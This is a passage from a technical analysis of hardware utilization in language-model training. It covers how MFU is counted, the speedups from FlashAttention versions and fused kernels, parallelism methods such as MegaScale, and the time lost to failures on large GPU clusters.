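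### Why the figures compare badly

Developers don't agree on how many FLOP a token needs. The test model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* has 8.03 billion parameters, of which 0.53 billion belong to the embedding table, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. A lookup needs no multiplication, so the paper leaves the table out. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, three defensible counts give different totals:

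- without the embedding table, with all attention comparisons: 57.9 billion FLOP per token
- with the embedding table and all attention comparisons: 61.1 billion
- without the embedding table, with only the half of the comparisons that a model needs for predicting the next token: 51.5 billion

A run that scores 40% on the paper's own count would score 42% on the second and 36% on the third at the same speed. The embedding table grows with the vocabulary, and Hagemann and colleagues warn that a large vocabulary inflates MFU.

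Long sequences widen these differences. Beam's MFU fell from 21% in pretraining to 13.7% and then 7.7% in midtraining, where its developers lengthened the sequences from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 and later to 512,000. The Beam report leaves attention out of its count of operations. That hardly matters in pretraining, but at 512,000 tokens attention can make up much of the work, so the reported MFU would understate how busy the chips were. The standard formula can overstate it, because Beam's developers pack several documents into one sequence and let each token attend only to its own document, so the chips skip many comparisons that the formula includes.

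Even a single tool can calculate MFU in two ways. The software behind *CCL-Bench 1.0* reads recordings of what chips did during a run. For GPUs, it estimates the FLOP from the model's architecture and divides by the full length of a step, including time spent waiting. For TPUs, it takes the FLOP from the recording and divides by the time when operations that perform FLOP were running. The second calculation excludes waiting time, so a TPU that idles for a third of each step can get the same score as one that never idles.

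The choice of peak throughput for the denominator causes a similar problem, as Behemoth's two percentages show. A 4-bit training run can even exceed 100% of the BF16 peak, according to the FP4 paper.

Mixture-of-experts models also lose utilization when work is spread unevenly across GPUs. Each GPU holds only a few of the experts, the sub-networks among which the model distributes its tokens. When a batch sends many tokens to one expert, the GPU that holds it has more to compute and store, and the others wait. Zhai and colleagues found that the load stayed fairly even in 97.1% of training steps, but in the rest it rose to as much as 2.6 times the balanced level, and GPUs could run out of memory. To prevent crashes, developers leave memory unused or recompute more intermediate results, and both lower MFU in the balanced steps too. Such a model may still be the better use of a chip, because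 it needs fewer FLOP per token.

The period that a figure covers can matter more than any of this. In a test on 512 GPUs, Zhai and colleagues chose a setting that left little spare memory and measured 30.0% MFU in normal steps. Each crash delayed training by 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. A safer setting ran without crashes at 24.6%. If every overload in the first setting caused a crash, 100 steps would take as long as about 146 normal steps, and average MFU would fall to about 20%, making training slower than with the safer setting.

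The medians in *Mecellem Models* exclude time spent saving checkpoints and testing the model. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training of Llama 3, despite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, so the 41% MFU on 16,384 GPUs corresponds to at least 37% of peak over the whole period. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because the GPUs slowed in the midday heat. In ByteDance's production run, MFU fell gradually for weeks until engineers traced the decline to irregular delays in parts of the code, such as the automatic clearing of memory.

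Disclosure is selective too. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) collected 276 models and took utilization rates from the original publications "where possible". Epoch's sample of 22 suggests that this was often impossible. Outsiders calculated some of the best-known figures, including GPT-3's (Google's researchers) and LLaMA's (Hagemann and colleagues). The table has no model from OpenAI after GPT-3, none from Google after PaLM and none from Anthropic. Several entries come from teams with an incentive to show a new training system at its best, and companies with poor utilization have little reason to publish. This probably makes the published level too high. The effect on the trend is harder to judge, since leading developers may have improved a good deal without disclosing it.

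### Newer software on the same chips

Comparisons on one type of chip avoid some of these problems because the peak stays the same. The A100 has the longest record. In 2021 tests included in Google's summary, Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source library for training large models, reached 32% to 39% utilization on 32 to 3,072 A100s. A year later, Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 51.4% on 64 A100s. Jiang and colleagues then measured 53.0% with Megatron-LM on 256 GPUs of that generation and 65.3% with their own system. Hagemann and colleagues reached up to 70.5% with a 13-billion-parameter model by searching for the best way to divide the work.

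Utilization rose 1.7x from the top of the 2021 range to 65.3% in just under three years, or 1.2x a year. That is faster than Epoch's trend across all chips, but the tests used models and clusters of different sizes. Batch size alone can change utilization. On 256 GPUs, Megatron-LM reached 47.7% with a batch of 256 sequences and 53.0% with 768.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both systems trained a model of the same size on the same number of GPUs. On 12,288 GPUs, Megatron-LM reached 41.2% utilization and ByteDance's system reached 55.2%, making it 1.34 times as fast. ByteDance's system would train on 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

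Yet part of this gain should be counted as algorithmic progress. Jiang and colleagues added their improvements one at a time on 256 GPUs, and MFU rose by 17.6 percentage points in total. Almost half of the rise, 8.6 points, came from three changes to what the model computes or how it learns: the side-by-side layers, attention limited to nearby tokens, and an optimizer that tolerates larger batches. The team used them because they did not noticeably harm learning in trials with a 13-billion-parameter model. The remaining improvements, which did not alter the calculation, raised MFU from 53.3% to 62.3%, a factor of 1.17. Zhai and colleagues found gains of a similar size, averaging 1.13x and 1.14x over two competing systems.

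The same tests support Byrnes's point that utilization falls unless engineers keep working on it. With the batch size fixed, Megatron-LM's utilization dropped from 53.0% on 256 GPUs to 44.7% on 1,024, and from 48.7% on 3,072 to 41.2% on 12,288. Each fourfold increase in GPUs reduced the speed per chip by about 15%. If larger clusters generally lose that much, 2021 software would have done considerably worse on 2024 clusters than on those of 2021, and Llama 3's 41% would be real progress over the 30% that Megatron-Turing NLG reached on a seventh as many GPUs.

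MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, holds more of the conditions fixed. Companies submit the time their systems take to train a given model to a given quality. When two rounds use the same number of the same chip, software explains most of any difference in time. A better score does not necessarily mean higher utilization, because a submitter can also save time by reaching the target quality in fewer steps. Google calls MLPerf the gold standard for comparing platforms, but said at the time of PaLM that the benchmark's tasks did not yet represent models of that size.

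The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar test on a small scale, with a fixed target and a fixed machine, and its records also mix system and algorithmic progress. The PyTorch upgrade that cut training time by 9% was a system record, because the same calculation took less time. An optimizer that reaches the target in fewer steps sets an algorithmic record, which would also lower the FLOP count. Gundlach's figure for the speedup from everything other than fewer FLOP is only 1.1x, and the PyTorch upgrade alone nearly accounts for it. Either the other system improvements were small, or changes to the model that ran less efficiently on the chip cancelled them out.

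## How much of the gain comes from fused kernels

Published utilization has stayed roughly level since 2022, yet over the same years programmers made attention several times faster on a given chip by using fused kernels, which carry out several operations in one pass and so access main memory less often. The best known, FlashAttention (Dao, Fu et al., 2022), appeared a month after PaLM, too late to contribute to the earlier rise in utilization. It speeds up a whole training run by about 1.1x to 3x, depending mainly on how much of each step is spent on attention.

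### Why standard attention wastes time

Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and averages vectors called values. Each token has one of each in every head. For N tokens and vectors of dimension d, the calculation is:

S = QKᵀ (scores, N × N)

P = softmax(S) (weights, N × N)

O = PV (output, N × d)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in a row add up to 1.

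A standard program uses a separate kernel for each line. The first kernel writes the scores to main memory. The second reads them back, computes the weights and writes those to memory, and the third reads the weights and produces the output. The scores and weights are both N × N matrices, which are far larger than the inputs. In a test with GPT-2 medium (64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 16 heads of dimension 64), the scores of one layer fill 2.1 GB in a 16-bit format, while the queries fill 0.13 GB.

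The two matrix multiplications take 4·N²·d FLOP. Writing and reading both large matrices once moves 8·N² bytes, so at any sequence length the chip does d/2 FLOP per byte, or 32 for heads of dimension 64. An A100 with a memory speed of 2 trillion bytes a second can do 156 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte. Standard attention can therefore reach at most about a fifth of peak, and in practice it reaches less because the softmax also takes time and many programs make further passes over the matrices.

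### How FlashAttention avoids the traffic

Each of the A100's 108 processors has its own 192 KB of memory. Together these small memories are about ten times as fast as main memory. A full score matrix doesn't fit in one of them, so FlashAttention divides the work into tiles. The kernel loads a block of keys and values and a block of queries, computes the scores for those blocks only, adds the result to the output, and discards the scores.

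The softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on the total for its whole row and a tile contains only part of the row. The kernel therefore keeps two running numbers per row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of the exponentials so far. Subtracting m from every score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store. For each new block of scores s and values v, the kernel updates both numbers and the output:

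m_new = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) · ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) · O + Σ e^(s − m_new) · v

After the last block, it divides O by ℓ. The original version divided at every step, and the second version moved the division to the end. For a row with scores 1, 2 and 4, where the first block holds 1 and 2, m is 2 and ℓ is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.37 after that block. The score of 4 then raises m to 4, and ℓ becomes e⁻² × 1.37 + 1 = 1.19. Computing e⁻³ + e⁻² + 1 all at once gives the same number, so the method is exact apart from rounding.

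Since the scores never leave the chip, a single kernel can do both multiplications and the softmax. The backward pass needs the attention weights again, so FlashAttention recomputes them tile by tile from the stored row statistics. This speeds up training because the chip can redo the arithmetic faster than it can fetch the weights from main memory. Recomputing a whole forward pass, however, slows training down, as the NVIDIA tests showed.

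In the GPT-2 medium test, which covered the forward and backward passes of attention on an A100, the fused kernel did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, so it was 5.7 times as fast. Like any faster kernel, it raises MFU, but the speedup does not appear in a study that measures algorithmic progress in FLOP.

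Such a study would, however, credit the approximate forms of attention that researchers were developing at the time, which cut the FLOP count from roughly N² to roughly N. Dao and colleagues compared several of them with FlashAttention on Long-Range Arena, a benchmark with sequences of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Reformer trained only 1.3x faster than a standard Transformer. Linformer trained 2.5x faster, but its average score was 54.9, compared with 59.3 for the standard Transformer. FlashAttention trained 2.4x faster and scored 59.8.

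The saving in memory traffic was largely a one-time gain. If a processor's on-chip memory holds M numbers, the kernel passes over the queries about N·d/M times, and each pass moves N·d numbers. Total traffic is then proportional to N²d²/M, compared with N² for the standard method. With d = 64 and M = 50,000, this is about 12 times less, close to the ninefold reduction in the test. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory, so the speedups in later versions had to come from other sources.

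### What the successive versions gained

The speedup from the first version of FlashAttention depends heavily on the baseline. On eight A100s, GPT-2 small took 9.5 days to train with Hugging Face's popular library, 4.7 days with Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. All three models predicted text equally well. FlashAttention was 3.5x faster than Hugging Face, which fits the 3x that Byrnes mentions, but only 1.7x faster than Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA had already tuned. Against an even stronger baseline, NVIDIA's record MLPerf entry for the language model BERT-large, FlashAttention cut training from 20.0 minutes to 17.4, a 15% speedup on sequences of only 512 tokens. Each of those times varied by about a minute and a half between runs.

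The first version of FlashAttention still used only 25% to 50% of an A100's peak, while well-tuned matrix multiplications reach 80% to 90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) attributes much of the difference to how the kernel divided its work. The kernel gave each processor one head of one sequence, which left processors idle when a batch contained only a few long sequences. Groups of threads also had to exchange partial results. The second version splits long sequences across processors and avoids most of the exchanges. It runs about twice as fast as the first and reaches up to 73% of peak in the forward pass.

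On the H100, the same kernel reached only 35%. That chip's peak is 3.2 times the A100's, but it computes exponentials, which the softmax needs, far more slowly than it does matrix arithmetic. With heads of dimension 128, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) had one group of threads compute exponentials while another used the matrix units at the same time. This overlap, together with instructions specific to the H100, brought the forward pass to 75% of peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

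NVIDIA's next data-centre chip, the B200, doubles the rate of matrix arithmetic on each processor but computes exponentials no faster. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles, whereas the multiplications would take 2,048 on an H100. Their kernel computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units, and it skips most of the rescaling by e^(m − m_new), which matters only when the maximum rises a lot. It reaches 71% of peak. The polynomial is probably less useful on the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200 and is one of the two chips on which *FLAMIA* (2026) tests low-precision attention kernels.

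| Version | Chips | Tokens per sequence | Baseline | Speedup | Covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100 | 1,024 | standard attention | 5.7x | kernel | Dao and colleagues |
| 1 | 8 A100 | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 3.0–3.5x | whole training | Dao and colleagues |
| 1 | 8 A100 | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 1.7x | whole training | Dao and colleagues |
| 1 | 8 A100 | 512 | MLPerf record | 1.15x | whole training | Dao and colleagues |
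| 2 | A100 | 512–16,384 | version 1 | about 2x | kernel | Dao |
| 2 | 8 A100 | 2,048 | version 1 | 1.04–1.08x | whole training | Dao |
| 2 | 8 A100 | 8,192 | version 1 | 1.29x | whole training | Dao |
| 3 | H100 | 512–16,384 | version 2 | 1.5–2.0x forward, 1.5–1.75x backward | kernel | Shah and colleagues |
| 4 | B200 | 1,024–32,768 | NVIDIA's cuDNN 9.13 | 1.1–1.3x forward | kernel | Zadouri and colleagues |
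| 4 | B200 | 32,768 | version 2 | 3.6x forward, 3.15x backward | kernel | NVIDIA |

The best forward-pass figures on the three chips are 73%, 75% and 71% of peak. Kernel engineers have thus kept utilization level since 2023 as the hardware changed, which largely fits Byrnes's Red Queen account. Without new kernels, utilization would have fallen steeply. If version 4 runs at its best speed on the longest sequences, NVIDIA's figure of a 3.6x speedup over version 2 implies that version 2 reaches only about 20% of a B200's peak.

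There is not much left to gain on the B200. Well-tuned matrix multiplications reach 80% to 90% of peak on earlier chips, and matching that would make version 4's forward pass 1.1x to 1.3x faster. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) already reports an average gain of 7.3% over version 4 across 24 test cases, and *AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to search for further gains. Version 4 has also lost its advantage over NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, because newer releases of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and run about as fast.

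### From kernel speedup to run speedup

The earlier example of a 3x attention kernel that made a whole step only 1.25x faster follows from a general formula. If attention takes a share f of the step and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole step is:

run speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A kernel that is 3x faster gives the following results:

- attention takes 15% of the step: 1 / (0.85 + 0.05) = 1.11x
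- attention takes 40%: 1 / (0.60 + 0.133) = 1.36x
- attention takes 80%: 1 / (0.20 + 0.267) = 2.14x

Even an infinitely fast kernel could not do better than 1.18x in the first case.

The formula can also be used to estimate attention's share of training time from a measured speedup. Dao trained models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with the first two versions of FlashAttention. The second version's kernel is about twice as fast as the first, but with 2,048 tokens per sequence, it sped up training by only 4% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. This implies that attention took about 7% and 16% of each training step under version 1. With 8,192 tokens, training sped up by 29%, which implies a share of about 45%.

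Sequence length affects the total gain just as strongly. Compared with training without FlashAttention, version 2 was 1.4x faster at 2,048 tokens and 2.8x to 3.1x faster at 8,192. Between those lengths, the larger model's utilization fell from 48% to 26% without FlashAttention but rose from 66% to 72% with version 2. These percentages count all attention comparisons, including the half that a language model doesn't need. Leaving out that half lowers the 72% to about 60%, if the model has the dimensions OpenAI published for its GPT-3 model of that size. The speedups stay the same, because both programs get the same FLOP count.

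Longer training sequences may help explain why published utilization has been flat. GPT-3 trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and Llama 3 mostly on 8,192. Some of the benefit of better kernels probably went into keeping utilization steady as sequences grew.

Frontier models gain less from fused attention kernels than Dao's small models do at the same sequence length, because wider models spend a larger share of their arithmetic outside attention. In a model the size of GPT-3, attention accounts for 2.7% of the FLOP at 2,048 tokens. If standard attention runs at a fifth of the speed of the other arithmetic, it takes 12% of the step time, and a kernel that is 3x faster speeds up training by 1.09x. At 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for 10% of the FLOP and 36% of the time, and the same kernel speeds up training by 1.31x. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, but it would have to be much lower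 for a 3x faster kernel to make training nearly 3x faster.

Multiplying successive kernel speedups doesn't give the speedup of a training run either, because each improvement leaves less time for the next one to save. If attention takes 40 of the 100 units of time in a training step, a 3x faster kernel cuts the step to 73.3 units, of which attention takes 13.3. Doubling the kernel's speed again saves 6.7 units and makes the step another 1.10x faster. The kernel is now 6x faster than at the start, but the run is only 1.5x faster. Multiplying the top kernel figures for the four versions in the table (5.7, 2, 2 and 3.6) gives about 80x, which doesn't match the speedup of any real training run. Two of those factors are also both speedups over version 2, measured on different chips.

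When kernels speed up separate parts of a step, their time savings add, as the commenter on Byrnes's post said. If a 3x speedup in attention saves 26.7 units of the same 100-unit step, and a 2x speedup in normalization saves 10 of another 20, the step falls to 63.3 units. That is a 1.58x speedup, compared with the 6x that multiplying the kernel speedups would give. Whole-run speedups do multiply if each is measured from the previous improvement. For Dao's larger model at 8,192 tokens, training was 2.19x faster with version 1 of FlashAttention than without FlashAttention, and version 2 made it another 1.29x faster, for a total speedup of 2.81x.

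### Fusing the rest of the step

Normalization, activation functions and similar operations also spend most of their time moving data to and from memory. Three such operations in a row, each with its own kernel, read and write the whole array three times. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, so it can be almost three times as fast.

Compilers can do much of this fusion automatically. *Liger Kernel* (2024), a collection of fused training kernels, lists torch.compile for PyTorch and Google's XLA as examples of such compilers. With torch.compile, a developer adds little to the model's code, and the compiler finds operations it can merge and generates the kernels. *TorchTitan* (2024), a PyTorch system for training language models, applies torch.compile to one Transformer layer at a time. The layers are identical, so the compiler has to run only once.

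Fused kernels can speed up a single operation far more than a whole training run. In the *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025), torch.compile makes an activation function called PolyNorm up to 12.9x faster than plain PyTorch, and a hand-written kernel is faster still. But if PolyNorm took 5% of a training step, the compiler's 12.9x speedup would make the run only about 5% faster. For whole models, *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) repeats an estimate from earlier work that fused kernels raise training throughput by 10% to 30%.

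Automatic fusion does not always help. In *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), torch.compile ran a common pattern, in which two matrix multiplications feed one activation function, at only 35% to 94% of the speed of unfused PyTorch. The compiler could not merge multiplications with different weight matrices. Hand-written kernels did merge them, and ran 2.0x to 2.5x faster than unfused PyTorch at small batch sizes. The test covered only inference. Dao and colleagues point out that simple fusion saves less in training, because the program normally has to write intermediate results to memory for the backward pass.

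### Longer contexts

Fused attention also lets developers train on longer texts, which can produce better models. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less than the 4.7 days Megatron-LM needed with sequences of 1,024. The longer context lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to 17.5. On a task of classifying cases from the European Court of Human Rights, extending the input from 512 to 8,192 tokens raised the score from 72.2 to 80.7, though at 16,384 tokens the score was 79.2. PyTorch's *FlashAttention-3*, a blog post on the third version, credits the first two versions with contributing to the growth of context lengths from 2,000–4,000 tokens in GPT-3's time to 128,000 in GPT-4. It is hard to say how much of that growth would have happened anyway. By the standard formula, GPT-2 small uses about 40% more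 FLOP per token with the longer context, which an analyst would record simply as more compute.

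## How much of the gain comes from better parallelism

No single chip can train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Since 2021, individual improvements in dividing the work have made training ordinary (dense) models about 1.1x to 1.3x faster. One system trains mixture-of-experts models up to 1.9x as fast as standard open-source software. Little of this shows up in published utilization figures, because chips in larger clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

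### How developers divide a model

Large training runs combine up to four methods.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, the set of sequences the model processes before each parameter update. The copies exchange their gradients once per step, and all of them wait for the slowest.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips, which each do part of the multiplication and then combine their results. In Megatron-LM, this takes four exchanges per layer in a forward and backward pass. The chips can't continue until they have the combined result, so developers usually keep this method within one machine of eight GPUs, where the links are much faster than the network between machines.

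Pipeline parallelism places consecutive layers on different chips. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others. To shorten these gaps, developers cut the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the stages. Idle time then depends on the number of stages (p), the number of micro-batches (m) and the number of separate blocks of layers that each stage holds (v):

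idle time / working time = (p − 1) / (v · m)

In ByteDance's large benchmark, for example, each copy of the 175-billion-parameter model occupied 64 GPUs, with eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. The 12,288 GPUs held 192 copies, and each copy processed 32 of the batch's 6,144 sequences. If a micro-batch is one sequence, idle time with one block of layers per stage would be 7/32, or 22%, of working time. ByteDance used six blocks per stage, which would lower idle time to 3.6%. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) introduced this interleaving of blocks in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* and found that it raised throughput by more than 10%.

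Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token travels to its experts and back, which adds two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The other GPUs also have to wait for those with popular experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains why these models are harder to run efficiently as they grow. A larger dense model needs more GPUs but also gives them more arithmetic, so communication doesn't take a larger share of the step. Adding experts increases the memory a model needs, and therefore the number of GPUs, without increasing the arithmetic per token.

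*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares parallelism layouts for mixture-of-experts models of 700 million to 18 billion parameters and finds that MFU differs by up to 3.1x between them. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of micro-batches per pipeline stage. MFU falls sharply as that number approaches one and stops improving once it reaches about four.

### Why utilization falls on larger clusters

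Part of each step takes the same time however many chips share the work. Copies of a model exchange the same volume of gradients whether they have processed one sequence or a hundred, and the idle time at the ends of the pipeline doesn't shrink either. A simple model separates this fixed time from the rest:

step time = a·q + c

MFU = U · a·q / (a·q + c)

Here q is the number of sequences per GPU in each step, a is the time that one sequence per GPU adds, c is the fixed time, and U is the utilization the system would reach if c were zero.

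Jiang and colleagues published enough step times to test this. With a batch of 768 sequences, Megatron-LM took 40.0 seconds per step on 256 GPUs (q = 3) and 11.9 seconds on 1,024 (q = 0.75). Dividing the 28.1-second difference by the difference of 2.25 sequences per GPU gives a = 12.5 seconds, which leaves c = 2.5 seconds and U = 56.6%. The table compares the model's predictions with the measurements. The fit used only the 256-GPU and 1,024-GPU rows.

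| GPUs | Batch | Sequences per GPU | Step time, predicted | Step time, measured | MFU, predicted | MFU, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 3 | 40.0 s | 40.0 s | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 512 | 768 | 1.5 | 21.3 s | 21.2 s | 49.8% | 49.9% |
| 1,024 | 768 | 0.75 | 11.9 s | 11.9 s | 44.5% | 44.7% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 2 | 27.5 s | 29.0 s | 51.4% | 48.7% |
| 6,144 | 6,144 | 1 | 15.0 s | 14.8 s | 47.0% | 47.8% |
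| 12,288 | 6,144 | 0.5 | 8.8 s | 8.6 s | 40.3% | 41.2% |

Two constants from small clusters predict the step times of clusters up to 12 times larger to within 6%. The constants also show that utilization depends less on the number of GPUs than on how much work each one has. With one sequence per GPU, Megatron-LM reached 47.7% utilization on 256 GPUs, 46.7% on 768 and 47.8% on 6,144.

A developer could keep utilization up by enlarging the batch along with the cluster. But beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves each update very little, and the model needs more text to reach the same quality. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider a fixed batch the more realistic test.

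In a mixture-of-experts model, communication between experts grows with the number of tokens, so it raises a rather than the fixed term, and lowers U. Such a model can therefore start with low utilization and still lose little as the cluster grows.

### What better software gained

The first large gain after 2021 came from storing intermediate results more economically, which made full recomputation unnecessary. Korthikanti and colleagues calculated where the memory went. For each token, and for each of the D numbers that represent it, a layer stores

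34 + 5·H·T/D bytes

with H attention heads and T tokens per sequence. For GPT-3 the second term is 80, so the intermediate results of attention fill 70% of the memory. They are large but easy to recompute. Selective recomputation discards only these, which adds 2.7% to the arithmetic of a model like GPT-3.

When eight GPUs share a layer through tensor parallelism, they divide most of the stored results, but each keeps a full copy of the results for normalization and dropout (a step that randomly zeroes some values). These account for 10 of the 34 bytes. The same team also removed this duplication with sequence parallelism, which assigns each GPU an eighth of the tokens for these operations. For GPT-3, the two methods together reduce storage per GPU from 10 + 24/8 + 80/8 = 23 bytes to 34/8 = 4.25, less than a fifth as much.

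In a 22-billion-parameter model, one layer took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation, 27.2 with full recomputation and 20.3 with the new methods. The new methods made whole training steps 1.29x to 1.32x faster than full recomputation did, for models from 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For the 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 GPUs, MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%.

The gain from selective recomputation overlaps with that of FlashAttention, which appeared in the same month and also avoids storing the attention weights. A program that already uses FlashAttention gains little more from selective recomputation, so multiplying the two published speedups would count some of the saving twice.

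ByteDance's MegaScale went after communication. Its main technique is to overlap communication with arithmetic, for example by cutting a matrix multiplication into chunks and sending one chunk's result while the chip computes the next. Jiang and colleagues added each change in turn to Megatron-LM on 256 GPUs:

| Change | MFU | Speedup over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, batch of 256 | 47.7% | — |
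| Attention and feedforward side by side | 52.3% | 1.10x |
| Attention limited to nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.02x |
| Overlap in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 1.04x |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 1.05x |
| Overlap in data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.03x |
| Faster kernels | 61.2% | 1.03x |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.02x |
| Optimizer that allows a batch of 768 | 65.3% | 1.05x |

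The three kinds of overlap together make training 1.12x faster. The speedup attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. For instance, side-by-side layers give the program more arithmetic to do while it communicates, so the later gains from overlap might be smaller without them.

A test on 256 GPUs also understates how much overlap helps on a large cluster. Fitting the same two constants to MegaScale's step times gives a = 10.3 seconds and c = 1.2 seconds, so the fixed time is less than half of Megatron-LM's. This reduction saves 1.3 seconds per step, which is about a sixth of the total saving on 256 GPUs and more than half of it on 12,288. The fixed time includes idle pipeline stages and other overhead as well as communication, so not all of the 1.3 seconds comes from overlap.

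If ByteDance's baseline already included NVIDIA's 2022 improvements, the two gains multiply to about 1.45x (1.3 × 1.12). That would be most of the 1.7x rise in utilization between the 2021 and 2024 tests on A100-generation chips. The rest would come from faster kernels, larger batches and changes to the model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer ByteDance system in similar detail. It reports that communication took 32% of training time for an internal mixture-of-experts model on NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation. ByteDance has since used the system for most of its large mixture-of-experts training jobs, some on more than 10,000 GPUs.

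The benchmark model has 352 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer, and each token uses three of them. Within a machine, the new system replaces tensor parallelism with expert parallelism for the experts and splits the attention work by tokens. By the paper's formulas, this cuts the data that eight GPUs exchange to 37.5% of the former volume for the experts and to 31% for attention. The system also merges communication and arithmetic into single kernels, so a GPU can start on the first pieces of data before the rest arrive.

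On 1,440 GPUs, a training step took 4.19 seconds, compared with 7.90 seconds for Megatron-LM, a speedup of 1.88x. Training on a trillion tokens would take 8.2 days instead of 15.5. On smaller clusters with the same batch size, the speedup was 1.65x to 1.81x. MFU fell from 32.5% on 240 GPUs to 27.9% on 1,440 because each pipeline had fewer micro-batches.

Jin and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately. On a single machine with eight GPUs, the new layout raised MFU by 15% to 33% across six models. Merging communication into the kernels shortened training steps by 7% to 13%. Unlike MegaScale's side-by-side layers, these two changes don't affect what the model computes.

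The 1.88x depends on a weak baseline, since it implies that Megatron-LM reached only about 15% MFU on 1,440 GPUs. Jin and colleagues say they chose the best configuration for each system, but they used a months-old version of Megatron-LM and ran it with tensor parallelism inside each machine. A newer version might have closed part of the gap. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain of up to 1.71x on Intel hardware from custom kernels for the experts and a better way of distributing the optimizer's data.

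Faster chips make this kind of work necessary again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a kernel that sends tokens to their experts, does the experts' arithmetic and collects the results in one continuous pipeline. For each token and expert, the larger V4 model does 6·h·d FLOP and transfers 3·h bytes, or 2·d FLOP per byte, where h is the width of the model and d is the width of the expert. All the communication can happen during the arithmetic only if the chip's arithmetic speed, divided by the speed of its network link, is at most 2·d. If a chip is already at this limit, doubling its arithmetic speed requires a link twice as fast or experts twice as wide to keep the communication hidden.

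### Losses outside a normal step

A slow machine can hold up an entire cluster. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of their machines were substantially slower than the rest, with some taking about 10% longer to do the same calculation. At that rate, a test on 32 machines (256 GPUs) has a 15% chance of including a slow one, while a run on 1,536 machines (12,288 GPUs) almost certainly includes several. Removing the slow machines raised MFU by about 0.7% and made it consistent across runs.

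Restarts take time that MFU doesn't measure. With Megatron-LM, setting up the connections among 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds. ByteDance cut this to under 5 seconds, and its setup on more than 10,000 GPUs took under 30 seconds. Over 100 restarts, even the 2,048-GPU delay would have totaled 29 hours. ByteDance's production run spent over 90% of its time on effective training.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Llama 3's training run on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted unexpectedly about every three hours. A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. Hardware problems caused 78% of its interruptions, most often faults in GPU memory.

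The same approach works poorly at about 100,000 GPUs. Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections takes 200 seconds, compared with 17 on 16,000 GPUs. That leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Meta's new method restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU, while the other copies keep running. Training then stalls for 3 minutes per failure, and effective training time rises to 80%. If MFU is 40% while training runs, average utilization over the whole period rises from 18% to 32% of peak.

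The 1.8x gain depends heavily on the failure rate. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean a failure every 50 minutes, and training would already run 80% of the time with the old method. The 44% was also calculated from the recovery time and the failure interval rather than measured over a long run. Evidence for larger clusters comes only from simulations. *SPARe* (2026) simulates 600,000 H100s and finds that spreading spare copies of the work differently improves training time by 40% to 50%.

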